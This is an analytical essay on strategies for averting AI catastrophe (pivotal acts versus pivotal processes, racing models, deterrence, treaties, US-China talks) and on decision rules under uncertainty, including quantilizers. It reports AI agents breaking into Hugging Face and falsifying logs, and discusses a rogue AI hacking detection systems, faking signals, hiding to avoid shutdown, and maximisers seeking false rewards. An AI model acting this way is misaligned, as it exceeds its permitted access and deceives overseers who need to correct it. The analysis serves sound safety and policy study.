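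Critch gave no example of a company that had gone wrong in this way, and he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to accept the idea. But he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that AGI companies should shut down the others by force. Many more had joked that a company should melt the world's chip factories as soon as it had AGI. He wanted the jokes to stop too, because an outsider who hears one can't tell whether the speaker means it. One commenter pointed out that if many people in AI safety advocate pivotal acts, the decision-makers whose cooperation they need will trust the whole field less.

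Another commenter thought a company's attitude would hardly matter. They argued that if the company builds an aligned AGI, its staff will ask the AGI what to do, and it will talk them out of acting alone if that is a bad idea. Rivals can foresee this, on the commenter's view, so the plan shouldn't make them race any harder. But the commenter leaves out the years before the AGI exists, when the company is hiring, competing and deciding how much testing to do. Staff who are suspicious and in a hurry are less likely to build an AGI that gives good advice. Rivals also can't inspect the AGI, so they have to plan for it being misaligned, or aligned only with its owners.

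### Does one company have to do everything?

Critch accepts most of the case for a pivotal act, including the claim that one careful project doesn't stop a careless one. But he denies that the first company to build a safe AGI should therefore use it to destroy everybody else's hardware. Long before it has AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to neutral, influential people who had not believed them possible, and those people can help bring in regulation. The argument for the act depends on the assumption that technologists have to do all the work and make all the judgements themselves.

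A reader described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AGI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this framing.

The same reader warned that a shock doesn't make officials wiser, though it may change their priorities. Someone who had met the drug regulators and set up vaccine factories before Covid-19 would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. Persuading outsiders with evidence therefore also takes years of preparation, but a company can do it openly.

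Critch thinks humanity should develop a way to disable computers by force in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics but do much less harm to everything else than bombs would. But he objects to AGI companies planning to own such devices. Similarly, a town could reasonably want someone to be able to cut off the power to a dangerous factory, but not want that person to be the factory's main competitor.

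### The pivotal process

Critch proposes instead that many institutions reach the same result together, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it in their own territory. He expects the process to be safer, because it changes the world gradually, and easier, because nobody would have to alarm everyone else or recruit people who think like villains.

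He openly asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough to keep humanity safe, and he didn't claim that the states and companies would manage to coordinate.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded mild because of those gaps. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He also asked whether drones would kill that country's leaders, and who would control the drones. Until Critch made the plan more specific, he said, nobody could tell whether it was less frightening than burning all GPUs.

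Other readers tried to fill in the details, with worrying results. One, who seemed to know a good deal about computer security, thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosives. The immune system might then be a network of missiles, one of which would launch whenever a program flagged a computer as running a rogue AI, even by mistake. A launcher in the United States could fire on a computer in China or Russia.

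Another reader doubted that the detector could be secure. Spotting a rogue AI among all the world's computers would be so complicated that other computers would have to do most of it, and a superhuman AI could probably hack such a complex system. The AI might hide until nobody could switch it off, or fake the signal that an emitter had fired.

Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work among many institutions doesn't make the enforcement any gentler. But it does mean that more people have to agree beforehand, which protects against the unilateralist's curse because the most optimistic actor can no longer go ahead alone. Yudkowsky now relies on a similar protection when he defends air strikes under a treaty. That is close to Critch's position that humanity should have the means of shutdown but an AI company should not. The two disagree more about how much force the task needs than about who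 should use it.

A harder objection for Critch is that nobody in the discussion could name a process that would work. With the usual example of a pivotal act, it is at least clear why the world would be safe afterwards, because nobody else would have the hardware to build an AGI. One commenter couldn't see how a distributed process would make the world safe. Another suggested that it might ensure nobody built an autonomous AGI until someone had solved alignment. The response was that the process would have to achieve this before any company could carry out a pivotal act, and that a crash programme to solve the technical problem had much better odds.

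### Should people avoid the subject?

Bensinger liked the idea of pivotal processes. He objected to treating people as villains for saying that humanity might need a pivotal act, because those who believed it would then keep quiet and nobody would examine their plans. He expected a plan rushed out at the last minute to be much more dangerous than one that people had discussed openly for decades.

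He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests that might have been faulty. This made the tests less likely to cause harm, but the lack of testing did far more harm than faulty tests would have. Similarly, a company that brings in more partners and more approvals is less likely to destroy the world itself, but if it slows down so much that a careless rival finishes first, everyone dies anyway. In 2022 Bensinger favoured slowing the whole field, but he thought that adding unnecessary steps for the most careful project while it was aligning its AGI would be close to suicide.

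A critic of pivotal acts thought that gentler proposals, rather than pivotal acts, carried a stigma on LessWrong, because many people there believed in sudden change and drastic action and dismissed anything milder as too optimistic. Bensinger then offered to publicly encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously, while saying that he gave them only a 2 to 5% chance of being how the future is saved, if Critch and others would do the same for pivotal acts.

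Bensinger and Critch are partly talking about different things. Most of the harm Critch describes comes from a company that hires and competes while intending to shut down its rivals, and a researcher who writes an essay comparing possible acts doesn't do that. But rivals who read the essay can't know which companies' staff agree with it. The discussion Bensinger wants would probably be safest if people outside the AI companies led it and said clearly who they think should hold the power to act.

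### A race between two companies

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum modelled the fear of racing as a two-player game. Its author used software to do the algebra and did not check the results carefully, but the game is simple enough to rebuild with round numbers.

Two equally capable companies each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back. A company gets 1 if it wins, and 0 if its rival wins or both hold back. A catastrophe gives both companies −1. Every attempt to build AGI has a chance $p$ of ending in catastrophe.

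If the winner can stop all other projects, which is what a pivotal act would allow, there is only one attempt even when both companies race, and each is equally likely to make it. Without such control, both make an attempt, and humanity has to survive both. When both race, each company's expected value is therefore

$$\text{with control: }\tfrac12(1-p)-p,\qquad\text{without control: }\tfrac12(1-p)^2-\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]$$

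The table shows what one company can expect from each combination of choices.

| This company | Its rival | *p* = 0.6, control | *p* = 0.6, no control | *p* = 0.3, control | *p* = 0.3, no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | −0.40 | −0.76 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Holds back | Races | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Races | Holds back | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

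Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and the winner can take control. A company that expects its rival to race should race too, because its expected payoff is −0.40 if it races and −0.60 if it holds back. Humanity will face one attempt either way, and racing gives the company a half chance of being the one to make it. If the company expects its rival to hold back, it should hold back too. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither company would gain by changing its choice alone.

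Without control, a company that joins the race adds a second attempt and a second chance of killing everyone, so holding back is better whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore hold back. The possibility of a pivotal act means they may race instead and face a 60% chance of catastrophe.

The outcome with control depends on what each company believes about the other. At $p=0.6$, a company should race if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race, and a rumour about melting chip factories might convince it of that. At $p=0.9$, it should race only if it is about 94% sure its rival will.

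At $p=0.3$, both companies race whether or not the winner can take control. If the winner can't, both companies make an attempt, and the total risk of catastrophe is $1-0.7^2$, or 51%. If the winner can, there is only one attempt, so the possibility of a pivotal act lowers the risk to 30%.

More generally, without control both companies are sure to race only if $p$ is below one third. Between one third and one half, one company races and the other does best to stand aside. If they can settle which one stands aside, there is a single attempt with or without control. Control therefore reduces the risk when attempts are fairly safe, and can increase it when they are more likely than not to end in disaster. This is a problem for pessimists who argue for a pivotal act, because they tend to think an attempt is very dangerous.

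They have a good answer, though. In the calculation, the companies hold back at $p=0.6$ because both know the danger, but Yudkowsky's argument is largely about builders who don't believe the warnings. Suppose both companies believe that $p$ is 0.3 when it is really 0.6. The companies will race either way. The true risk is then 84% without control and 60% with it, so control helps.

The values assigned to the outcomes also matter. If a company thinks its rival's victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe, worth −0.5 instead of 0, it will race if its rival races until $p$ reaches 60%, even without control. Control therefore prevents a second attempt in a wider range of cases. Governments that fear each other's success may be in this position more often than companies.

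However, the game holds $p$ fixed, whereas Critch objected that planning to take control makes everyone less careful. At $p=0.3$, the benefit of control disappears if this carelessness raises the danger of the single attempt above 51%. The game also assumes that the winner stops everyone else without starting a war.

### Letting governments threaten each other

Recent proposals move the power to stop AI projects from companies to states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

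Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no powerful state could safely ignore a rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could do what it liked with other countries. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run, and as a last resort by attacking the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

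Deterrence uses the fear among rivals that worries Critch to keep the peace. A country that planned a pivotal act would invite an attack before it could finish, so it would have less reason to try. In the race game, deterrence removes the payoff of 1 for winning, and without that payoff racing never does better than holding back. Deterrence also needs no trust between the countries, which is a large advantage over most treaties.

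Deterrence requires each country to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance how a confrontation would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to let others see what happens inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, adds that the threat has to be credible, so governments must be able and willing to carry it out. Governments may be too slow to develop the methods in time. Security at AI projects would also have to keep out criminals and terrorists while still letting foreign governments look in and do damage, and a company can hardly aim for that level of security.

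*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, because a mutual threat slows both sides down. But better surveillance could make secret sabotage impossible, and AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattack. That would leave only missiles, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. A government unsure what its rival was building would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

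The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because any country with the means can strike without asking the others. If several governments watch the same data centre, the most alarmed one decides whether it is attacked. MAIM doesn't require them to agree, as Critch's process would.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that even a plan that gives governments a shared right to destroy a cheat's computers could fail if they took days to act. By then the cheating country might have disrupted its enemies' armed forces, flown in troops to defend the data centres, and secretly disabled any shutdown mechanism built into the chips. One possible remedy is to ban the United States and other countries from having any military presence near their own data centres, but it is hard to imagine a US government agreeing. Forethought adds that the arrangement gets more complicated once more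 than two countries could make very fast progress.

### An international halt, and how it might backfire

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed answer so far to Yudkowsky's complaint that Critch had left the enforcement vague. It would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI applications. Countries would limit the computation used to train a model, track AI chips and check how they are used. They would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. The plan is a pivotal process in Critch's sense because many governments would carry it out together.

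Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might check that a country was obeying a research ban. The inspectors would work for a body that could include staff from several signatory countries, since governments would not trust one another to check their own compliance. Countries might have to ban research on training a model across many scattered computers, because such training would make chips much harder to monitor. The paper leaves open which other research to restrict.

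In *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a LessWrong post named after the initials of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the writer lists three ways in which a ban could increase the danger:

1. A secret laboratory might win the race after the more responsible companies had stopped.
2. Companies might speed up as a ban became likely, in order to finish before it took effect.
3. A ban on publishing AI research might hold back safety research, because the two overlap.

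On the third point, the writer quotes Soares, who said in 2023 that researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems should keep their findings private if those findings could make AI much more capable. If researchers did this, the secret laboratory would not learn about the latest safety methods either.

How much the first danger matters depends on how risky the responsible companies already are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading company would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time and a secret laboratory 60% of the time, and that a successful ban would remove the risk. If $f$ is the chance that a secret laboratory defeats the ban, the risk under the ban is $0.6f$, so the ban increases the risk if $f$ is above one half. If the figures are 90% and 95% instead, the ban increases the risk only if it fails more than about 95% of the time. The writer puts the risk between 10%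 and 90%, and so has more reason than MIRI to worry about a ban that fails.

A commenter defended the plan on each point. Secret projects are easier to start now, while hardly any controls exist, and a good ban would leave them with fewer chips and less money. A bad ban might improve their chances of winning, which the commenter called the post's strongest objection. Companies might rush before a ban, but with weaker systems than they would have later. The threat of a ban might also make some of them behave better, to show that they didn't need one. Safety research could continue in secret, as weapons research does at Los Alamos, and only some of it would need to be secret.

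The rush before the ban is the hardest of these to judge, because the same announcement could make companies hurry or behave well. A company has a reason to be careful if it expects officials to exempt careful developers, but if it expects a complete ban, it has nothing to gain from a good reputation and may try to finish before the ban starts. Negotiators could reduce this danger by freezing training while they work out the details, but companies would still expect the freeze and might rush to finish before it.

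The commenter then suggested that the argument was really about two other questions, as the table shows.

| | Superintelligence is hard to build | Superintelligence is easy to build |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is very likely | The ban could plausibly work | The ban leaves the field to secretive people who want power |
| Catastrophe is very unlikely | The ban does little harm but wastes time | The ban gives up large benefits for nothing |

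The post's writer agreed, and thought that superintelligence is easy to build and the danger moderate. The writer also thought that people disagree so strongly about AI risk that some would rebel against any ban on principle, probably in secret. The writer and the commenter disagreed mainly about whether a small group could build superintelligence with few chips. If it could, a treaty that tracks chips would not protect people. The commenter expected that, in the near future, the work would need large resources. The writer replied that publicly available models could already help a small group get further than before.

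### What the United States and China have agreed

The talks between the United States and China in autumn 2026 test Critch's hope that outsiders would act once they had seen the evidence. By then there was alarming evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recalled that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

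After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, their governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what the countries would tell each other.

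Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warned the other. He expected that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested including accidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

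A channel like this could make deterrence less dangerous, though it can't stop an AI project. A government that sees a cyberattack coming from the other country needs to know whether an escaped AI launched it or a general ordered it. A quick explanation might prevent a retaliatory strike, but only if that government believes it.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he also expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a small step towards the inspections a treaty needs, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on dangerous models unless the two countries agree how to recognise them.

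Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement released after the meeting contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement also would not slow the development of more powerful AI, since a country could obey it fully and still build an AGI that escaped human control.

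The competition continued throughout. Two days before the Shenzhen summit began, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relations would allow. He said China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. That resembles the race game in which each side dreads the other's victory.

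So the evidence led both governments to talk to each other about accidents, which partly supports Critch, but not to limit what their companies build. Trump's position was unclear. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

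On 22 November Wang, who had helped write the case for deterrence the year before, published an essay warning that humanity could hardly expect to keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. VOA reported that he called on AI researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

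## What other decision rules could replace expected value?

Whether a ban, a race or a pivotal act makes the world safer depends on probabilities that nobody can measure, and small changes in them often reverse the answer. Someone who distrusts such numbers needs another way to choose, or at least a safer way to use them. Some psychologists recommend ignoring most of the evidence, and some policy analysts recommend settling for a good enough option. Some philosophers replace single probabilities with ranges, and AI researchers have designed a rule that chooses partly at random.

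### Simple heuristics

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. A house buyer who satisfices decides what she needs, views houses one at a time and buys the first that meets those needs.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that ignoring information, as such shortcuts do, can make a judgement more accurate, even when getting and using the information takes no effort. This is a stronger claim than the usual defence, which is that shortcuts save enough effort to justify a slightly worse answer.

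Their evidence includes 20 studies that compared ways of answering questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, uses past cases to estimate how much weight to give each clue. "Tallying" gives every clue the same weight and counts how many point to each school. "Take-the-best" checks the clues one at a time, starting with the one that is right most often, and stops at the first that separates the two schools.

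Regression fitted the past cases better than tallying did, but tallying and take-the-best both predicted new cases better than regression on average. Take-the-best used only 2.4 clues on average, while the other methods used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists who were asked to guess the result consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by splitting a method's prediction error into three parts:

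$$\text{total error}=(\text{bias})^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over many samples of data. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is the randomness that no method can predict. A flexible method can have no bias and still predict badly, because it fits the random quirks of one sample along with the real pattern.

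Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves always fit the sample more closely, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree 4) predicted new observations best. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A degree-2 curve predicted its temperatures better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true pattern.

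Suppose a funder wants to predict how many useful papers a research group will publish. A detailed model is right on average, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 6. A crude rule is 3 papers too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 2. Leaving out noise, their average squared errors are

$$\text{detailed: }0^2+6^2=36,\qquad \text{crude: }3^2+2^2=13$$

The crude rule is much better. If she had four times as many past groups to learn from, both variances would fall to about a quarter. The errors would then be 9 for the detailed model and 10 for the crude rule, so the detailed model would be slightly better.

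Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that no heuristic is good or bad in itself, because its success depends on the environment. The take-the-best heuristic beat a more elaborate version of itself in one artificial environment and lost to it in another. So although the scarcity of data on AI risk seems to be a strong argument for simple rules, it doesn't guarantee that they will work. A researcher who predicts school dropout rates can find out which method suits her problem by testing each on schools she has set aside. AI risk researchers can't run an equivalent test, because there are no past AGIs to test on.

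Even tallying requires knowing whether each clue makes the outcome more or less likely. Low writing scores probably go with high dropout rates, but people disagree about whether having fewer AI companies makes a catastrophe less likely. The studies also count every mistake equally. A rule that stops at the first useful clue could be right about most schools and still be a terrible way to decide whether to switch on a dangerous machine, because it might miss a later clue that shows the danger.

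A defender of simple rules can answer that a detailed model of AI risk has the same problems and more numbers to get wrong. That is a good reason to distrust the detailed model, but it doesn't help anyone choose between simple rules such as "never speed up AI" and "keep the most careful company in front", which lead to opposite decisions.

### Robust satisficing

Policy analysts who work on problems such as climate change use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where they can list what might happen but can't say how likely each possibility is. Many of them recommend robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

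*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a version that Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In one study, Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax combined with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. They ran a model of the economy under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and looked for a policy that never did much worse than the alternatives. They could see which assumptions favoured adding the subsidies, without having to choose one forecast.

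The next table uses invented numbers to show how the rule differs from expected value. A funder has three options and three models of how AI development might go. Each entry is the change in humanity's chance of survival, in percentage points.

| Option | One company pulls far ahead | Companies stay level | Progress slows | Average | Models with a gain of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back the most careful company | +12 | −3 | 0 | 3.0 | 1 |
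| Fund alignment research | +4 | +3 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Train treaty inspectors | +1 | +2 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

If the funder considers the models equally likely, backing the company has the higher expected value. If she considers a gain of one point good enough, robust satisficing favours backing the inspectors, although they do only half as much good on average.

The best argument for the rule is that the company's lead depends on a guess. If she lowers the chance that one company pulls ahead from a third to a quarter, and splits the rest equally, the company's average falls to 1.9 and research overtakes it with 2.3. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is the main worry behind robust satisficing. The policy that is best under someone's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities the evidence allows.

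She could instead choose the option that comes first in the most models, but here the options tie, with each first in one model. Mogensen and Thorstad show another problem with this rule by comparing the models to voters. Suppose 60% of voters want a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want only a tax. If the ballot has two versions of the combined policy, the 60% may split evenly between them and the tax wins. This doesn't happen when people can vote for every option they find acceptable. Since an analyst can divide a policy into any number of versions, a rule that counts the models in which each option is acceptable is less likely to give a different result because of how she happened to divide it.

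The choice then depends on what gain counts as acceptable. If the funder requires two points, research wins, because it passes in two models and the other options pass in one each. If she requires five, only the company passes in any model. Whoever sets the threshold can therefore pick the winner. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from Lempert's group on where to set it, so decision-makers presumably choose for themselves. They should set it before they see the estimates, just as a company's managers should set a danger threshold before training a model.

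Lempert's group usually measures success by regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same model. Mogensen and Thorstad object that adding an option nobody wants can then change the result. Suppose an option passes in a model if its regret is at most one point, and research and inspectors each pass in two models. Adding a fourth project that gains two points if progress slows and nothing otherwise raises the regret for research in the slow-progress model from 1 to 1.5. Research then passes in only one model, so the inspectors win, even though neither project has changed.

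They prefer a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes. An Earth too hot for life would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. But a fixed threshold doesn't help someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky was in 2022. If no option offers her an acceptable chance of survival in any model, every option scores zero, and the rule gives her no basis for choosing the best one.

The rule may also assign probabilities after all. Counting the models in which an option succeeds gives each model equal weight, which looks the same as calling them equally likely. To avoid this, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest counting different sets of probabilities instead of different models of the world. If the evidence is too vague to single out any set as correct, the share of sets that favour an option isn't the probability of anything. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and they admit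 that it is harder to use when the models describe different ways the world might be, as in the table, because exactly one of them is then true.

### Ranges of probability

If the evidence really is that vague, a person might do better to state a range. Suppose a safety project has between a 5% and a 15% chance of helping, and between a 4% and a 12% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. The chance of helping minus the chance of harming lies between

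$$5-12=-7\quad\text{and}\quad 15-4=+11\text{ points}$$

Doing nothing scores zero, which is inside the range, so no verdict follows.

This calculation assumes that the chances of help and harm can vary separately. But both might depend on how much influence the project has, so that harm is always four-fifths as likely as help. The difference is then 5 − 4 = 1 point at the low end and 15 − 12 = 3 points at the high end, so the project is worth doing across the whole range. A result that runs from negative to positive is therefore a reason to check whether help and harm depend on the same unknown.

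Often it won't, or nobody can tell, and one response is to pick a best guess anyway. The midpoints here are 10% and 8%, so the project goes ahead with a margin of two points. According to Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves called this the "sceptical response" to her worry about cluelessness, the inability to tell which of two acts will have better consequences overall. Greaves thought this response might be right in the end but wanted to explore alternatives. Mogensen went further, arguing that no single number could reasonably sum up our uncertainty about even a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation once we count the long-run effects.

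Someone who keeps the range needs a rule for using it. A cautious rule judges each option by its worst expected value, so it rejects the project because of the −7. A permissive rule allows an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every admissible probability, so it allows both the project and doing nothing. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the cautious rule bases decisions on the most pessimistic probabilities, and that the permissive rule can allow a bad option because it does well under a single eccentric set of probabilities.

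### Consequences nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks the problem is worse than a wide range. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starts from the fact that many possible futures haven't occurred to us at all, so we can't give them even a rough probability. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

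1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, a person must expect that an idealised version of herself, who reasons far better, would find its total consequences better.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she can't say how that idealised self would compare them.
3. Her understanding is that coarse for any two actions.

So someone who cares equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times has no reason of that kind to prefer one action over another. In *Quotes*, DiGiovanni applies the same doubt to AI safety, and is sceptical that anyone can weigh the ways it might backfire against its benefits without judging arbitrarily.

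DiGiovanni rejects the common reply that unknown benefits and harms should cancel out, because not knowing which are larger is different from knowing that they are equal. A funder who discovers a new way for her grant to do harm should also revise her view of what else she may have missed, but she can't say by how much or even in which direction.

Another objection is that every decision has consequences we are unaware of, yet we aren't clueless about every decision. A surgeon can't foresee everything that might follow from an operation, but can still judge whether to operate. DiGiovanni replies that we understand the causes far better in such cases, and that new discoveries have less often reversed the verdict. This reply is plausible for anyone trying to compare effects across the whole future of the universe. It is less convincing for a funder who only wants to lower the chance of extinction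 in the next 20 years, because she can ignore most of what DiGiovanni worries about. Her range may still include zero, but she can hope to narrow it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against the step from ranges to "no preference" in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, his entry in a 2026 competition for critiques of the unawareness argument. His objection depends on random choices between actions. Suppose two sets of probabilities both fit the evidence.

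| Option | Expected value on the first set | Expected value on the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 10 |
| Project C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss beats C on both sets, although neither A nor B does, and someone who takes ranges seriously should accept that as a reason to reject C. According to a judge's summary in *Results*, the same holds under standard assumptions for every single action that isn't best on any of the sets. If Thornley is right, impartial altruists can rule out some actions, even if they can't choose between the rest.

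The rule helps less when people are more uncertain, because it excludes fewer actions. If a third set of probabilities also fits the evidence, and on that set C is worth 6 while A and B are worth nothing, C becomes acceptable again because it is best there. Thornley also proposed a quick way to spot excluded actions, by comparing an action with slightly larger and smaller versions of itself, but he conceded in the comments that it doesn't work. People instead have to ask whether ideal reflection could lead them to judge an action the best of all those available, which is much harder to answer.

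He also draws an odd result from the view he is attacking. Suppose A is worth 10 on the first set and −5 on the second, B is worth the reverse, and C is worth −1 on both. A lottery with a 20% chance of A, a 20% chance of B and a 60% chance of C is then worth

$$0.2\times 10+0.2\times(-5)+0.6\times(-1)=0.4$$

on either set. Someone who holds the view must prefer this lottery to doing nothing. But its most likely result is C, which is worse than doing nothing on both sets, and she has no reason to prefer A or B to doing nothing either. With a single set of probabilities this can't happen, because a lottery is never better than all of its prizes.

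An older objection is that people who can't rank their options will make foolish trades. Suppose a funder has a slightly improved version of Project A and can't rank Project B against either the improved version or the original. She might swap the improved version for B and then B for the original A, ending with something she knows is worse than what she had. DiGiovanni replies that this assumes her later choices must ignore her earlier ones, and finds that assumption less plausible than the argument's first premise. The funder can avoid the loss by remembering that she started with the improved version and refusing the second swap.

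### Does cluelessness paralyse action?

DiGiovanni argues that even if nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action, people still have other reasons to guide them, so it doesn't follow that they should give up or do whatever they like. On this view, only impartial altruism and similarly far-reaching values stop giving guidance. Rules such as avoiding dishonesty still apply, and so do virtues such as compassion. For example, a person who can't tell whether deceiving the public would help humanity still has an ordinary reason not to deceive it.

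A reader commenting on *Cluelessness* thought its argument could never change a decision. If the argument is wrong, you should do whatever your expected-value calculation recommends, and if it is right, no other action is any better. So you may as well follow the calculation, however likely you think the argument is to be right. Another reader objected that the argument attacks the reasoning behind the calculation, so it makes little sense to keep the calculation's conclusion.

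The first reader has a good point about a choice between two honest grants. If the funder's estimates favour one and no other value is at stake, she loses nothing by following them. The case is different when a calculation recommends theft or deception. If cluelessness is true, the supposed benefit gives her no reason to steal, but the ordinary reason against stealing remains. So the case for theft or deception weakens as she takes the argument for cluelessness more seriously.

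The first reader also suspected that whatever undermines consequentialism undermines other ways of deciding. That may be true of rules people follow because of their results, such as keeping promises to be trusted. It is much less clear for someone who refuses to lie because she thinks lying wrongs the person she lies to.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, designed the "quantilizer", a decision rule for AI systems whose goals leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the system maximises expected utility, it might cause a crash because that makes the most money. A quantilizer starts from a trusted baseline range of actions, such as those a person would take in its place. It ranks these actions by estimated value and picks at random from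 the top fraction *q*.

This limits the harm even if nobody has told the system what counts as harm. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability that the baseline takes action $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm it does, which is never negative. Choosing from the top tenth makes the actions there at most ten times as likely as before and rules out all the others. In general, the new probability $Q(a)$ is at most $\gamma(a)/q$, so

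$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the baseline's.

For example, suppose the baseline chooses equally among 100 actions. One of them does 1,000 units of harm, and the others are harmless. The baseline's expected harm is 10. If a faulty estimate ranks the harmful action first, a maximiser takes it and does 1,000 units of harm. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes it one time in ten, so its expected harm is 100, exactly at the limit. A larger *q* is safer but gains less from the estimates, and at *q* = 1 the quantilizer imitates the baseline.

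The rule works best when the dangerous actions are also the ones that look most attractive. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies AI systems that sometimes receive false rewards, and gives a similar guarantee when those occur in few situations. It adds that choosing at random would achieve nothing if the false rewards were scattered by chance, because the problem is that a maximiser seeks them out.

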